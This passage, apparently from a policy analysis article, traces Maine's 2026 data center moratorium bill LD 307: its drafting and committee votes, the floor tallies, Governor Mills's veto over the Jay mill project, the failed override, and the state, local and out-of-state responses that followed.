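The Legislature did not have to act on the report. Amendment A said only that the energy committee "may report out a bill", meaning it could write one itself. That bill would have had to pass like any other.

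Maine elected a new Legislature and a new governor in November 2026, so the officials receiving the council's report and making those decisions would not have been the ones who agreed to the plan. Because the governor takes office in January, the council might also have changed chairs weeks before its deadline.

If legislators had passed no new rules, officials would have gone back to applying the existing ones on November 1, 2027. The governor's veto message listed these as requirements for grid connections, environmental permits, traffic, noise and utility services. One of the main disagreements over the bill was whether the existing rules were adequate. Representative Steven Foster, a Republican opponent, argued that existing environmental and local rules made a moratorium unnecessary. Senator Nicole Grohoski, a Democrat, said the state did not have "the correct regulatory regime on the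 books", according to News From The States.

Developers would have had good reason to apply as soon as the ban ended, because Maine's protection for pending applications could have shielded them from later rules. A law passed in the 2028 session might therefore not have covered the projects that had waited longest.

Legislators could have avoided this by extending the moratorium in the 2027 session. A later extension would have had to pass as an emergency law, facing the same two-thirds vote requirement and home rule obstacle as in 2026.

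Even a law passed on time might not have put new rules in place soon enough. If it had directed the PUC to design a new rate for data centers, the commission would have needed time to hear from utilities and customers and settle the details. Without temporary protections in the law, developers could have been applying for permits before anyone knew what data centers would pay for electricity.

Some protections didn't depend on the Legislature. The PUC already regulates rates, so it could probably have considered a separate rate for very large customers on its own. Towns could have used the council's guidance to write stricter land use rules, or passed local moratoriums as Bangor had done. Grohoski expected local resistance to continue if the state didn't act. She said data centers were "not going to happen anyhow" without rules that people trusted.

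## From placeholder to enactment: how the bill passed

LD 307 was an empty placeholder bill for its first year. Legislators then drafted the moratorium, debated it and sent it to the governor between February 12 and April 14, 2026.

### A year as a placeholder

The bill reached the House on January 30, 2025 as "An Act Regarding Energy, Utilities and Technology". It was a concept draft, and its summary proposed only to update "certain laws" on those subjects, according to BillTrack50. In effect, Sachs, the only sponsor, had reserved a bill number for any proposal that might come up later. She was also House chair of the energy committee, which received the bill the same day, according to an April 2026 press release from Maine House Democrats.

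The committee held one work session on the bill in 2025, on May 22, and set it aside. In June, the Legislature carried the bill over to any later session before the next election, according to LegiScan.

Maine's constitution limits new bills in the second year of a Legislature to a few categories, including budget matters and emergencies, but legislators can still take up a bill held over from the first year. By early 2026, the disputes in Wiscasset and Lewiston had made data centers a public issue, and Sachs already had a placeholder bill whose text could still be written.

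A placeholder's title gives the public no warning of what the bill will do. LD 307 still had its original title when it reached the Senate floor on April 8, 2026. The Maine Senate's *Advance Journal and Calendar* (2026) for that day does not contain the phrase "data center", so a Jay resident could not have found the bill by searching for it. The calendar lists LD 307 alongside other vaguely named bills, such as "An Act to Ensure the Proper Operation of the State".

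### A hearing on a different proposal

Sachs gave the bill its first real content at the public hearing on February 5, 2026. Her draft was a resolve, a type of law that serves a limited purpose and is not added to the permanent statutes. It would have created a "Maine Artificial Intelligence Data Center Coordination Council" but would not have stopped any projects. In her written testimony, Sachs said that available land and strong connectivity were drawing AI data centers to places like Maine. She did not explain where the idea for a council came from.

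After the hearing, the committee dropped "Artificial Intelligence" from the council's name and expanded the bill from a study of AI facilities to a moratorium on all data centers above the size limit.

FastDemocracy's *HP 207, An Act Regarding Energy, Utilities And Technology* lists testimony from seventeen organizations and public agencies, and from seven people who gave only a hometown. The organizations included Maine's two large utilities, the State Chamber of Commerce, AARP Maine, the Maine Labor Climate Council and five environmental groups. No data center company was on the list. Companies had little reason to travel to Augusta to discuss a study council, and nobody had yet proposed the moratorium.

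Those who supported the bill at that hearing were not endorsing a ban. Central Maine Power, for example, endorsed the council, but the committee held no second public hearing where the utility could comment on a bill that would delay some of its largest potential customers. The Natural Resources Council of Maine came closest to the final bill by suggesting a pause for large projects.

Joe Oliva testified for GrowSmart Maine and the Maine Broadband Coalition before either group had taken a position, and both later supported the moratorium. Oliva told the Associated Press that communities wanted to be in the conversation "early and often", according to WBUR.

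The change broke no rule, because a committee may rewrite a bill after its hearing. But it meant the people most affected by the moratorium had to argue their case at work sessions, where the public has no general right to speak, or in letters and newspaper columns.

Legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed moratoriums, but by mid-April only Maine's had passed a legislative chamber. In South Dakota, a one-year moratorium failed in a Senate committee after power plant owners and data center developers opposed it. Maine's committee faced less organized resistance at the start, partly because the industry had little presence in the state. The ban was also added late, which probably limited early opposition.

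### Four work sessions and three reports

The committee worked on the bill four times in 2026. Sachs proposed the moratorium on February 12, and the Sanford developers made their case on February 19. Members set the bill aside on both dates and again on March 4, then voted on it on March 5.

The final session was bitter. The Sun Journal reported that Senator Matt Harrington, the Sanford Republican, called the bill "a solution in search of a problem" and suggested that Sachs was pursuing a "personal vendetta" over his earlier criticism. Representative Valli Geiger, a Rockland Democrat, said she was disappointed by the idea that anyone would bring a bill just to upset a colleague. Representative Christopher Kessler, a South Portland Democrat, said he had wanted to give the Sanford project "a fair shake" but had grown more worried as he learned about it.

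All eight Democrats voted for the moratorium and all five Republicans opposed that version. The Republicans then split between two reports.

| Report | Recommendation | Senators | Representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (8 members) | Pass with Committee Amendment A | Lawrence, Grohoski | Sachs, Geiger, Kessler, Runte, Warren, Webb |
| B (3 members) | Pass with Committee Amendment B, which allowed exemptions | Harrington | Foster, Wadsworth |
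| C (2 members) | Do not pass | None | McIntyre, Paul |

FastDemocracy gives the vote as 11–2 instead of 8–5 because it counts Reports A and B together as support for the bill. That is technically fair, since both amendments contained a moratorium with the same size limit and end date, but it overstates support for a moratorium. Harrington and Representative Steven Foster signed Report B, yet both argued that Maine should not have a moratorium at all. They more likely saw the exemption as a way to limit the bill's damage than as part of a good law.

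Foster's vote against an exemption on the House floor in April fits that explanation.

### Electricity prices and water

Senator Mark Lawrence, a York Democrat, made the main argument about prices in the Senate debate on April 8. He said rising gas and oil prices were already raising electricity bills and that Maine did not need to "add an additional risk" while it had time to study the issue, according to News From The States.

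Lawrence's argument required only that data centers might raise customers' bills and that such a mistake would be hard to reverse. Customers can spend decades paying for a substation, while a developer who waited for the moratorium to end would lose 15 months.

Some evidence supported the opponents. States where demand grew faster had generally seen smaller price increases in recent years, and the Jay developer said its agreement with the utility required the data center to pay for any upgrades. But neither point showed what would happen to the price of the power itself, which depends on demand across New England.

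The underlying dispute was over who should bear the risk of a mistake. Ratepayers would pay if the state approved a harmful project, while a town like Jay might lose its only buyer if the state delayed a good one. Lawrence and his colleagues gave more weight to ratepayers, who were a much larger group, though each had less to lose.

Supporters also warned that data centers could use huge amounts of water for cooling. This argument was weaker against the projects legislators knew about, because Loring's cooling system was supposed to need no water, Sanford's water district had capacity to spare, and the Jay developers expected to use far less than the paper mill had. The concern made more sense for unannounced projects, since Maine had no assurance that their developers would choose similar sites or cooling systems.

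### Jobs and investment

"This is all about jobs for me," Foster said in the final House debate, the Sun Journal reported. Senator Jeff Timberlake, an Androscoggin County Republican, said he would not support a bill that held back business in Jay, a community he described as "dying for commerce."

Geiger answered in committee that data centers bring very few jobs once construction is over. The developers' own figures support her. The Jay project would have cost $550 million and created about 100 permanent jobs. Harrington also promised 100 long-term jobs in Sanford, from a data center that would have used more power than Jay's.

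Those ratios matter if the state is deciding how best to use a limited supply of electricity, but they matter less to a town choosing between 100 jobs and an empty mill. Geiger was right about the industry, but that doesn't mean the project was a bad deal for Jay.

Sachs doubted that the jobs would appear, saying in the final debate that data centers elsewhere had failed to deliver the employment and minimal impacts that developers had promised. A moratorium alone could not have tested such promises. Maine would also have needed rules that made developers keep them, such as permit conditions or enforceable agreements with towns. The study council was supposed to examine some of these.

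Business groups worried that the damage would outlast the 15-month moratorium. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, told the Associated Press that the bill showed Maine was willing to put "a blanket ban" on an industry it considered politically unfavorable. Supporters of data centers also said that local builders and unions would miss the chance to learn how to construct them. Montana Towers of the Maine Policy Institute, a free market group, dismissed many of the concerns about data centers as "luddite in nature".

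Sachs had argued in March that the bill was not against innovation and that Maine had always welcomed new industries. The moratorium's fixed end date supports her, since a state trying to drive an industry away would have little reason to plan for its return. But Diorio had a point about uncertainty. A company choosing a site for the next 20 years might worry less about a 15-month delay than about what legislators would do when it ended, and in April 2026 nobody knew what Maine's new rules would require.

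### Whether existing permits were enough

Foster argued in March that data centers already had to comply with environmental and local regulations. He said the fear people had stoked was "contrary to reality", because Maine would not get facilities as large as those in other states.

The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Republican case on jobs, because if no large data centers were coming, Maine would have lost very little from a moratorium on them. A data center's size should also be judged against Maine's own electricity use rather than against projects in other states. The Jay project would have been modest in Virginia, but it was large for Maine, which uses much less electricity.

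Senator Nicole Grohoski, a Hancock County Democrat, replied that under Maine's rules a data center could still leave some people worse off. Her answer was convincing on electricity costs, because a wetlands permit or an air license doesn't determine who pays for a new power line, and Maine had no equivalent of Minnesota's law on very large electricity customers.

Foster's answer was better on local environmental effects. State and local officials already reviewed wetlands, stormwater, air emissions and building plans. Supporters did not identify a permit that had failed to protect the public from a data center in Maine, though the state had no large data centers to draw examples from. A bill limited to electricity rates might have met Grohoski's main objection without stopping environmental reviews, but the committee did not offer the House that choice.

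### Dirtier power in other states

Harrington's most distinctive argument was that a ban could increase pollution. He told the Senate that developers would build the same projects in states that got 70 percent of their power from coal, and that Maine would be "the tailpipe" for the resulting emissions. In committee he had said Maine could instead host the industry "using clean energy."

The argument holds only if a company would build elsewhere instead of waiting, and if the electricity there would be dirtier than what it would have used in Maine. A company in a hurry might plausibly build elsewhere, but whether its electricity would be dirtier depends on the project and where it goes.

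A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. If it would otherwise run in Maine on natural gas fuel cells emitting 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, moving it to a coal-heavy grid that emits 0.8 tons would raise emissions by about 350,000 tons a year. Moving it to a grid that emits 0.3 tons would lower them by about 88,000 tons.

Harrington's example was close to a worst case, since only a few states get as much as 70 percent of their electricity from coal. Virginia, the largest data center market in the country, relies mainly on natural gas and nuclear power. The Sanford project, which Harrington was defending, planned to use natural gas for at least its first few years.

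Still, he identified a real limit of the bill when he told the committee, "You will have done nothing to stop data center development in this country." Supporters did not need to dispute this, because most of their case was about Maine's electric bills, land and water. A data center that moved to Kentucky would not add to demand on the New England grid, even if it added to carbon emissions. But one that moved to Massachusetts would still compete with Maine customers for power, and Maine would get none of the jobs or taxes.

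### Local choice

Supporters said the moratorium would give communities more influence. Geiger argued that most people did not want data centers where they lived, and Grohoski expected towns to keep blocking projects until the state wrote better rules.

But Wiscasset and Lewiston had stopped projects without a state moratorium. Towns could already refuse, so the bill's main effect on local decisions would have been to overrule towns that wanted a project, such as Jay. South Dakota's governor made the same objection to that state's proposal.

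Supporters reasonably answered that one town's approval can affect people who had no vote in it. A data center in Jay would pay taxes to Jay, while any increase in power prices would reach customers throughout the region. Local consent is therefore a poor test for costs that a town can pass on to others, though it works well for noise or traffic. House and Senate members debated whether the benefits to the former mill town outweighed the possible harm to the surrounding area.

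### The votes from March 26 to April 14

The House took up the three reports on March 24 and debated them two days later. Representative Lee of Auburn moved to end the debate, but members refused, 68 to 55. Members did not split on this motion the way they split on the bill. Sachs voted to end the debate, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 0* (2026), and so did Representative Mark Babin, a Republican who later voted against the moratorium. After the debate, the House accepted Report A.

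| Date | Chamber | Question | Yes–no | Yes share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | House | Accept Report A | 80–62 | 56% |
| April 6 | House | Engross the bill | 82–62 | 57% |
| April 8 | Senate | Accept Report A | 21–14 | 60% |
| April 8 | House | Enact | 83–66 | 56% |
| April 14 | House | Enact again, with new funding | 79–62 | 56% |
| April 14 | Senate | Enact | 21–13 | 62% |

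After the first vote, the bill stayed on the House's list of unfinished business for 11 days. The House had only accepted the committee's recommendation when Bloomberg Government's *Maine Weighs First-in-Nation Pause on Data Center Construction* (2026) reported on April 2 that the House had passed the bill and the Senate was reviewing it. The next day, the Maine House of Representatives' *The House Calendar* (2026) still listed the bill as awaiting adoption of Committee Amendment A. The session was due to end on April 15.

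The delay probably gave Sachs and the governor's office time to work on an exemption. Bloomberg Government reported that Mills had signaled support for the moratorium with some modifications, and legislative staff were estimating the cost of an exemption amendment that week.

On April 6 the House rejected that amendment and then engrossed the bill without it. According to the two official roll calls, 19 of the 29 members who had voted for the exemption also voted for the bill, and ten voted against it. Most members who wanted an exemption therefore preferred a moratorium without one to no moratorium at all. Both members named Boyer voted for the bill, so the one who had objected to a special deal for Jay supported the moratorium at that stage.

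The House's roll calls do not list members' parties, but other records show that some members crossed party lines. At least four Republicans voted yes on April 6: David Boyer, John Eder and David Woodsome, whom PolicyRisk lists as Republicans, and Irene Gifford, whose party appears in its records for another bill. Tiffany Roberts, whom PolicyRisk's *Maine LD 2173* lists as a Democrat, voted no in the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 736* (2026).

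Sachs later thanked colleagues for "strong, bipartisan support" in a statement from Maine House Democrats. The support was bipartisan, but calling it strong was generous, since no Republican on the energy committee backed the version that passed and the bill never got more than 57 percent of the votes cast in the House.

Two days after the House engrossed the bill, the Senate accepted Report A by a vote of 21–14, according to the Maine Senate's *Roll Call #906* (2026). Democrats held 20 of the 35 seats, so at least one vote in favor came from outside the party. The Senate then adopted the committee's amendment, gave the bill its second reading and engrossed it the same day. The House enacted it a few hours later, which left only the Senate's enactment vote.

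### Why the House enacted the bill twice

The $95,000 for the study council held up that last vote. Because the money was to come from the General Fund, Senator Peggy Rotundo, an Androscoggin County Democrat, moved on April 9 to place the bill on the Special Appropriations Table. News From The States reported that evening that legislators had given the moratorium final approval, but that it was still waiting for funding.

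LD 307 was one of 253 bills before the budget committee, which Rotundo led with Representative Drew Gattine, a Westbrook Democrat. *Budget committee funds data center ban, dozens of other measures* (Davis, 2026) reported that members had voted to move about 60 of the bills off the table, including LD 307, by the time they finished at about 12:20 a.m. on Sunday, April 12.

The vote on LD 307 was partisan. Representative Jack Ducharme of Madison, the lead Republican on the budget, said the moratorium would put "a closed sign on the big green bridge in Kittery", which carries the main road into Maine from New Hampshire. He objected to the policy rather than the cost, which was tiny compared with the one-time $4 million the committee approved for county jails in the same round of meetings.

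The committee removed that cost from the General Fund. Instead, the energy department would ask the Public Utilities Commission to reimburse it for supporting the council. Electricity customers might still have paid, but $95,000 is about 7 cents per person in Maine.

The committee changed the bill's funding, so both chambers had to vote again, because they have to enact identical text. The House's 83–66 vote on April 8 no longer counted, since it applied to a version that drew on the General Fund. If the committee had left the bill unchanged, only the Senate would have needed to vote again.

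Making the change on April 13 took several steps, because the Senate had to reopen a bill it had already engrossed:

1. Rotundo took the bill off the table and moved to suspend the rules so that the Senate could reconsider its text. She had an amendment prepared, which the Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for Senate Amendment to Committee Amendment "A"* describes.
2. Senator Stewart of Aroostook objected.
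3. Rotundo moved instead to send the bill to the budget committee. The Senate agreed, which put it at odds with the House, so the bill went back there.
4. The House withdrew its earlier approval of the text and adopted House Amendment B (H-1051), sponsored by Gattine. It made the same funding change as Rotundo's amendment.
5. The Senate gave up its own position and accepted the House's version.

Sending the bill to the budget committee was almost certainly a way around Stewart's objection. That committee had already decided over the weekend, and the House amended the bill the same day without waiting for another decision. The objection added an extra trip between the chambers but did not change the policy or the funding.

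The House enacted the revised bill on April 14. Votes for and against each fell by four from April 8 as absences rose from one to nine, so there was no sign that opinion had shifted. That evening the Senate voted 21 to 13. There was one fewer vote against than before because Timberlake was excused, according to the Maine Senate's *Roll Call #955* (2026).

The Legislature was due to adjourn the next day. The bill went to Mills without the exemption for Jay that the governor had requested. Sachs said she hoped Mills would sign it.

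## The veto, the failed override and what Maine did next

Mills vetoed LD 307 on April 24, 2026, ten days after the final votes. On April 29, the House voted on whether to override the veto; LegiScan mistakenly lists that day as the veto date.

### Why Mills vetoed a moratorium she supported

Mills agreed with most of the bill. In her veto message, she called a moratorium "appropriate" because of what massive data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states. She also supported the study council's goals. She objected that the bill made no exception for the data center planned at Jay's closed paper mill, and wrote that she would have signed it with one.

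Mills, a longtime resident of the same county, wrote that the mill's closure had been "a devastating blow" to the area. She also cited the local letters asking her to exempt the project.

The developer had solicited at least some of those letters from local leaders to give Mills "cover" for a veto, according to emails described in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* (O'Connor, 2026). The support may still have been sincere. Jay's officials had their own reasons to want a replacement for the mill, and Mills had publicly asked for an exemption two weeks before the veto. But the letters are weaker evidence of what the region wanted than her message implied.

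Her argument about existing rules was harder to reconcile with her support for a moratorium. She wrote that the Jay project and any other data center would have to meet Maine's "stringent and comprehensive" environmental standards and other existing rules. If those rules were enough, Maine had little need for a moratorium anywhere, and if not, the Jay project needed a closer look too. The better defense of her position is that the state needed time to plan, but making Jay wait was unfair because the town had already spent two years on its project.

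Mills could not add an exemption for Jay herself, so she had to choose between a moratorium that covered Jay and no moratorium at all. Her veto therefore also spared projects elsewhere in Maine, including one in Sanford that was at an earlier stage and might have used more power. Her message did not mention the Sanford project.

Sachs called the veto "simply wrong" in Maine House Democrats' *Sachs issues statement on governor’s decision to veto bill*. She pointed out that Mills's own artificial intelligence task force had recommended in fall 2025 that Maine develop a playbook for responding to data center proposals. She argued that LD 307 would have done that.

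The task force's advice supports the study council more than the moratorium, though, and Mills had promised in her message to create a similar body by executive order. The veto meant that Maine would not have a moratorium while that body worked. Sachs had a stronger argument when she said that protecting one project could have consequences for all ratepayers.

She also accused Mills of "resisting the will of a majority of Maine people," citing the floor votes and the thousands of people who had asked legislators to act. This evidence shows a lot of concern, but it doesn't establish what most residents wanted.

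### The override vote

Legislators returned on April 29 to deal with vetoes. Because LD 307 had started in the House, the House voted first. Representative Drinkwater of Milford moved to end the debate, but members refused, 70 to 65. They then voted 72 to 65 in favor of overriding the veto, short of the two-thirds majority required.

The 72 votes to override were a majority, but an override takes two-thirds of the members voting. With 137 votes cast, supporters needed 92. The veto stood, and the Senate never voted on the override.

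The table below applies the same two-thirds test to the earlier enactment votes, which needed only a simple majority.

| Vote | Yes–no | Two-thirds of votes cast | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| House enactment, April 8 | 83–66 | 100 | 17 |
| House enactment, April 14 | 79–62 | 94 | 15 |
| Senate enactment, April 14 | 21–13 | 23 | 2 |
| House override, April 29 | 72–65 | 92 | 20 |

The override would have failed even if the 13 absent House members had all voted for it. The result would have been 85 to 65, which is 15 votes short of two-thirds.

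The bill received seven fewer yes votes and three more no votes in the House than on April 14. Different members may have been present, so the totals don't show whether anyone changed sides. The Senate was much closer to two-thirds, but that would have mattered only if the House had overridden the veto first.

The bill had never had enough votes to override a veto, so supporters needed the governor's signature. House members took a large risk with the bill when they rejected an exemption, 115 to 29, on April 6.

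### A tax law and a new council

LD 713, another data center bill from the same session, did become law. It excludes new data centers from two business tax programs, which makes them less profitable, but officials can still approve them.

Mills signed the executive order creating the Maine Data Center Advisory Council on April 29, the day of the override vote. The council's goals are almost word for word the same as those of the council proposed in LD 307, and the two councils' reports would have been due three days apart.

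| | Coordination Council (LD 307) | Advisory Council (executive order) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 13, plus the chair | 17, including two co-chairs |
| Leadership | Energy commissioner | Energy and environmental protection commissioners |
| Meetings | At least 5 | 8 scheduled, plus 2 public listening sessions |
| Final report due | February 1, 2027 | January 29, 2027 |
| Large data center permits in the meantime | Paused | Allowed |

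The membership also overlaps heavily with LD 307's list, according to the Maine Department of Energy Resources' *Maine Data Center Advisory Council*. State officials, utilities, towns, organized labor and environmentalists have seats. One member is Jack Shapiro, who suggested a moratorium on large projects at the bill's hearing in February. Mills's council also includes a construction executive and representatives of the University of Maine and the Jackson Laboratory, a research institution. No member works for a data center developer.

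The opening clauses of Mills's *Executive Order 5* (Maine Governor's Office, 2026) cite forecasts that New England will get limited large-scale data center development compared with other regions, and they note public support for reusing former industrial sites. Both points favor planning over a ban, and the second applies to the former industrial site in Jay.

Besides starting a study, Mills's order directed the energy department to work with the Public Utilities Commission (PUC) to protect ratepayers as soon as possible within existing law. The protections were supposed to cover supply prices as well as the cost of lines and substations, and to make data centers pay the costs they cause. On May 20, the department wrote to the PUC asking it to gather information about how utilities handle large data centers, and the PUC opened a case. This was a modest start, but the council that LD 307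 would have created could not have met until late July.

At the council's two listening sessions, on August 27 and September 1, the vast majority of speakers raised many concerns about data centers, News From The States reported. Some residents spoke about the risks of missing out on the industry's growth.

The council released draft recommendations on environmental, energy and economic issues in the first week of December. According to Budion, it concluded that Maine needs thorough protections against data centers. Shepherd (2026) reports in *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do* that the proposed rules would remove several incentives developers often seek. Removing them would continue the approach legislators took in LD 713.

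In WGAN's *Maine's Data Center Debate* (2026), radio host Matt Gagnon questioned whether the state should treat data centers differently from other industries. The question is fair, since a megawatt used by a data center strains the grid no more than one used by a factory. The state could address his objection, at least on electricity, by writing rules for every customer above a certain size. Those rules would still apply mostly to data centers, because few other new customers would need 50 or 100 megawatts.

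The public can comment on the draft until 5 p.m. on December 11. The council's last scheduled meeting is on December 10, so members will not be able to discuss the final comments together in public unless the council adds another meeting.

### Towns pass their own restrictions

Without a state moratorium, more towns and cities began to consider their own. Sanford's 91-day pause was the first after the veto, and by late May officials in Westbrook and Brunswick were also considering moratoriums, according to Mainebiz's *Maine data center council powers up for first meeting*.

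The idea spread to Dover-Foxcroft, which was considering a six-month ban in September even though a data center was unlikely to be built there, O'Connor (2026) reported in *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers*. The headline describes the town as conservative, yet most of the opposition to LD 307 in the Legislature had come from Republicans.

In November, eight more towns adopted restrictions, according to Butts's press release for the Senate Democrats: Wells, North Berwick, Brownfield, Eliot, Peru, Freedom, Sabattus and Wiscasset. A year earlier, Wiscasset's selectboard had paused talks about a $5 billion project on town land.

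Local restrictions can do some of what LD 307 would have done. Sanford's pause stalled, at least for the summer, the project that the state moratorium would have stopped. A town can also tailor its rules to local concerns such as noise, and it doesn't have to use the state bill's 20-megawatt limit.

Local moratoriums protect only some communities, often for a short time. Bangor's six-month moratorium, passed in April, was due to expire around October unless the city extended it. Local ordinances also can't stop a data center elsewhere from raising a town's power prices.

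### New York and Oregon pause permits

New York, rather than Maine, became the first state with a data center moratorium. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order blocking new large data centers for up to a year, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026).

New York's moratorium covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Under that limit, Maine officials could have approved the full 26-megawatt version of the Loring project but not the 82-megawatt one in Jay. The higher limit suits a state facing much larger demand. Data centers and other big customers seeking grid connections in New York wanted more than 12,000 megawatts in total, over twice Maine's generating capacity.

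New York's legislature had passed a separate bill that could impose stricter and longer restrictions. It was awaiting Hochul's signature in late July, according to Park (2026) in *New York Becomes First State to Ban New Data Centers*.

By October, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek had paused data center permits statewide, and the pause was causing a dispute much like the one over Jay. Umatilla has more than 20 data centers operating or under development, about a fifth of the state's total. Its council declared a state of emergency over the expected loss of tax revenue and authorized the city manager to pursue legal remedies, according to Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). City staff said that reserves were healthy but that the pause could complicate borrowing for a new police station.

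Hochul and Kotek both used executive power. Mills thought a moratorium was appropriate, but her order did not impose one. She might have paused state permits for large data centers while exempting Jay, though it is unclear whether Maine law would have allowed that. Such an order also might not have bound towns.

### A second attempt at a moratorium

The project that Mills vetoed the bill to protect is moving forward again. JGT2, the mill's owner, applied for state permits on November 9, five months after its data center operator withdrew. Governor-elect Hannah Pingree responded that Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers. Her response suggests that she will be less sympathetic to the project than Mills when she takes office in January, but she did not promise to sign a moratorium.

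Pingree may soon have to decide on a new moratorium bill. On November 12, Senator Nicole Grohoski announced that she had resubmitted LD 307's moratorium for the new Legislature, which was due to be sworn in on December 2. Her bill keeps the end date of November 1, 2027, but leaves out the study council because Mills's council is already doing that work.

The important change is an emergency clause, which would put the ban into effect as soon as the governor signed it. Without one, the law would take effect on September 15 if the Legislature adjourns on its June 16 deadline, leaving a moratorium of only 47 days. If the governor signed an emergency law in mid-February, the moratorium would last about eight and a half months.

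That speed would require a two-thirds vote of all elected members, or 101 representatives and 24 senators if every seat is filled. LD 307 never got more than 83 votes in the House and 21 in the Senate. A supportive governor would remove the threat of a veto, but Grohoski would still need at least as many votes as an override takes. Opponents could also object on home rule grounds to an emergency ban on municipal permits.

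Grohoski said she was confident of "united, bipartisan support" from the new Legislature. The local restrictions passed since April give her some reason to be optimistic, but the bill would need many more votes than last time. If she can't get them, she could drop the emergency clause and move the end date into 2028.

A new ban's effect on the Jay project could depend on the timing of the state's permit review. If the ban passes before the Department of Environmental Protection begins reviewing the substance of JGT2's applications, the company will probably have to wait until November. If that review has begun, Maine's protection for pending applications might apply. If the department has already issued the permits, the ban would not cancel them.

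Senator-elect Sophie Warren, who voted for LD 307 on the energy committee, is introducing a companion bill based on the Advisory Council's recommendations. She wants data centers to protect ratepayers, water and land while creating well-paid jobs. Her bill would set the permanent rules, and Grohoski's would keep large projects from getting permits until those rules took effect.
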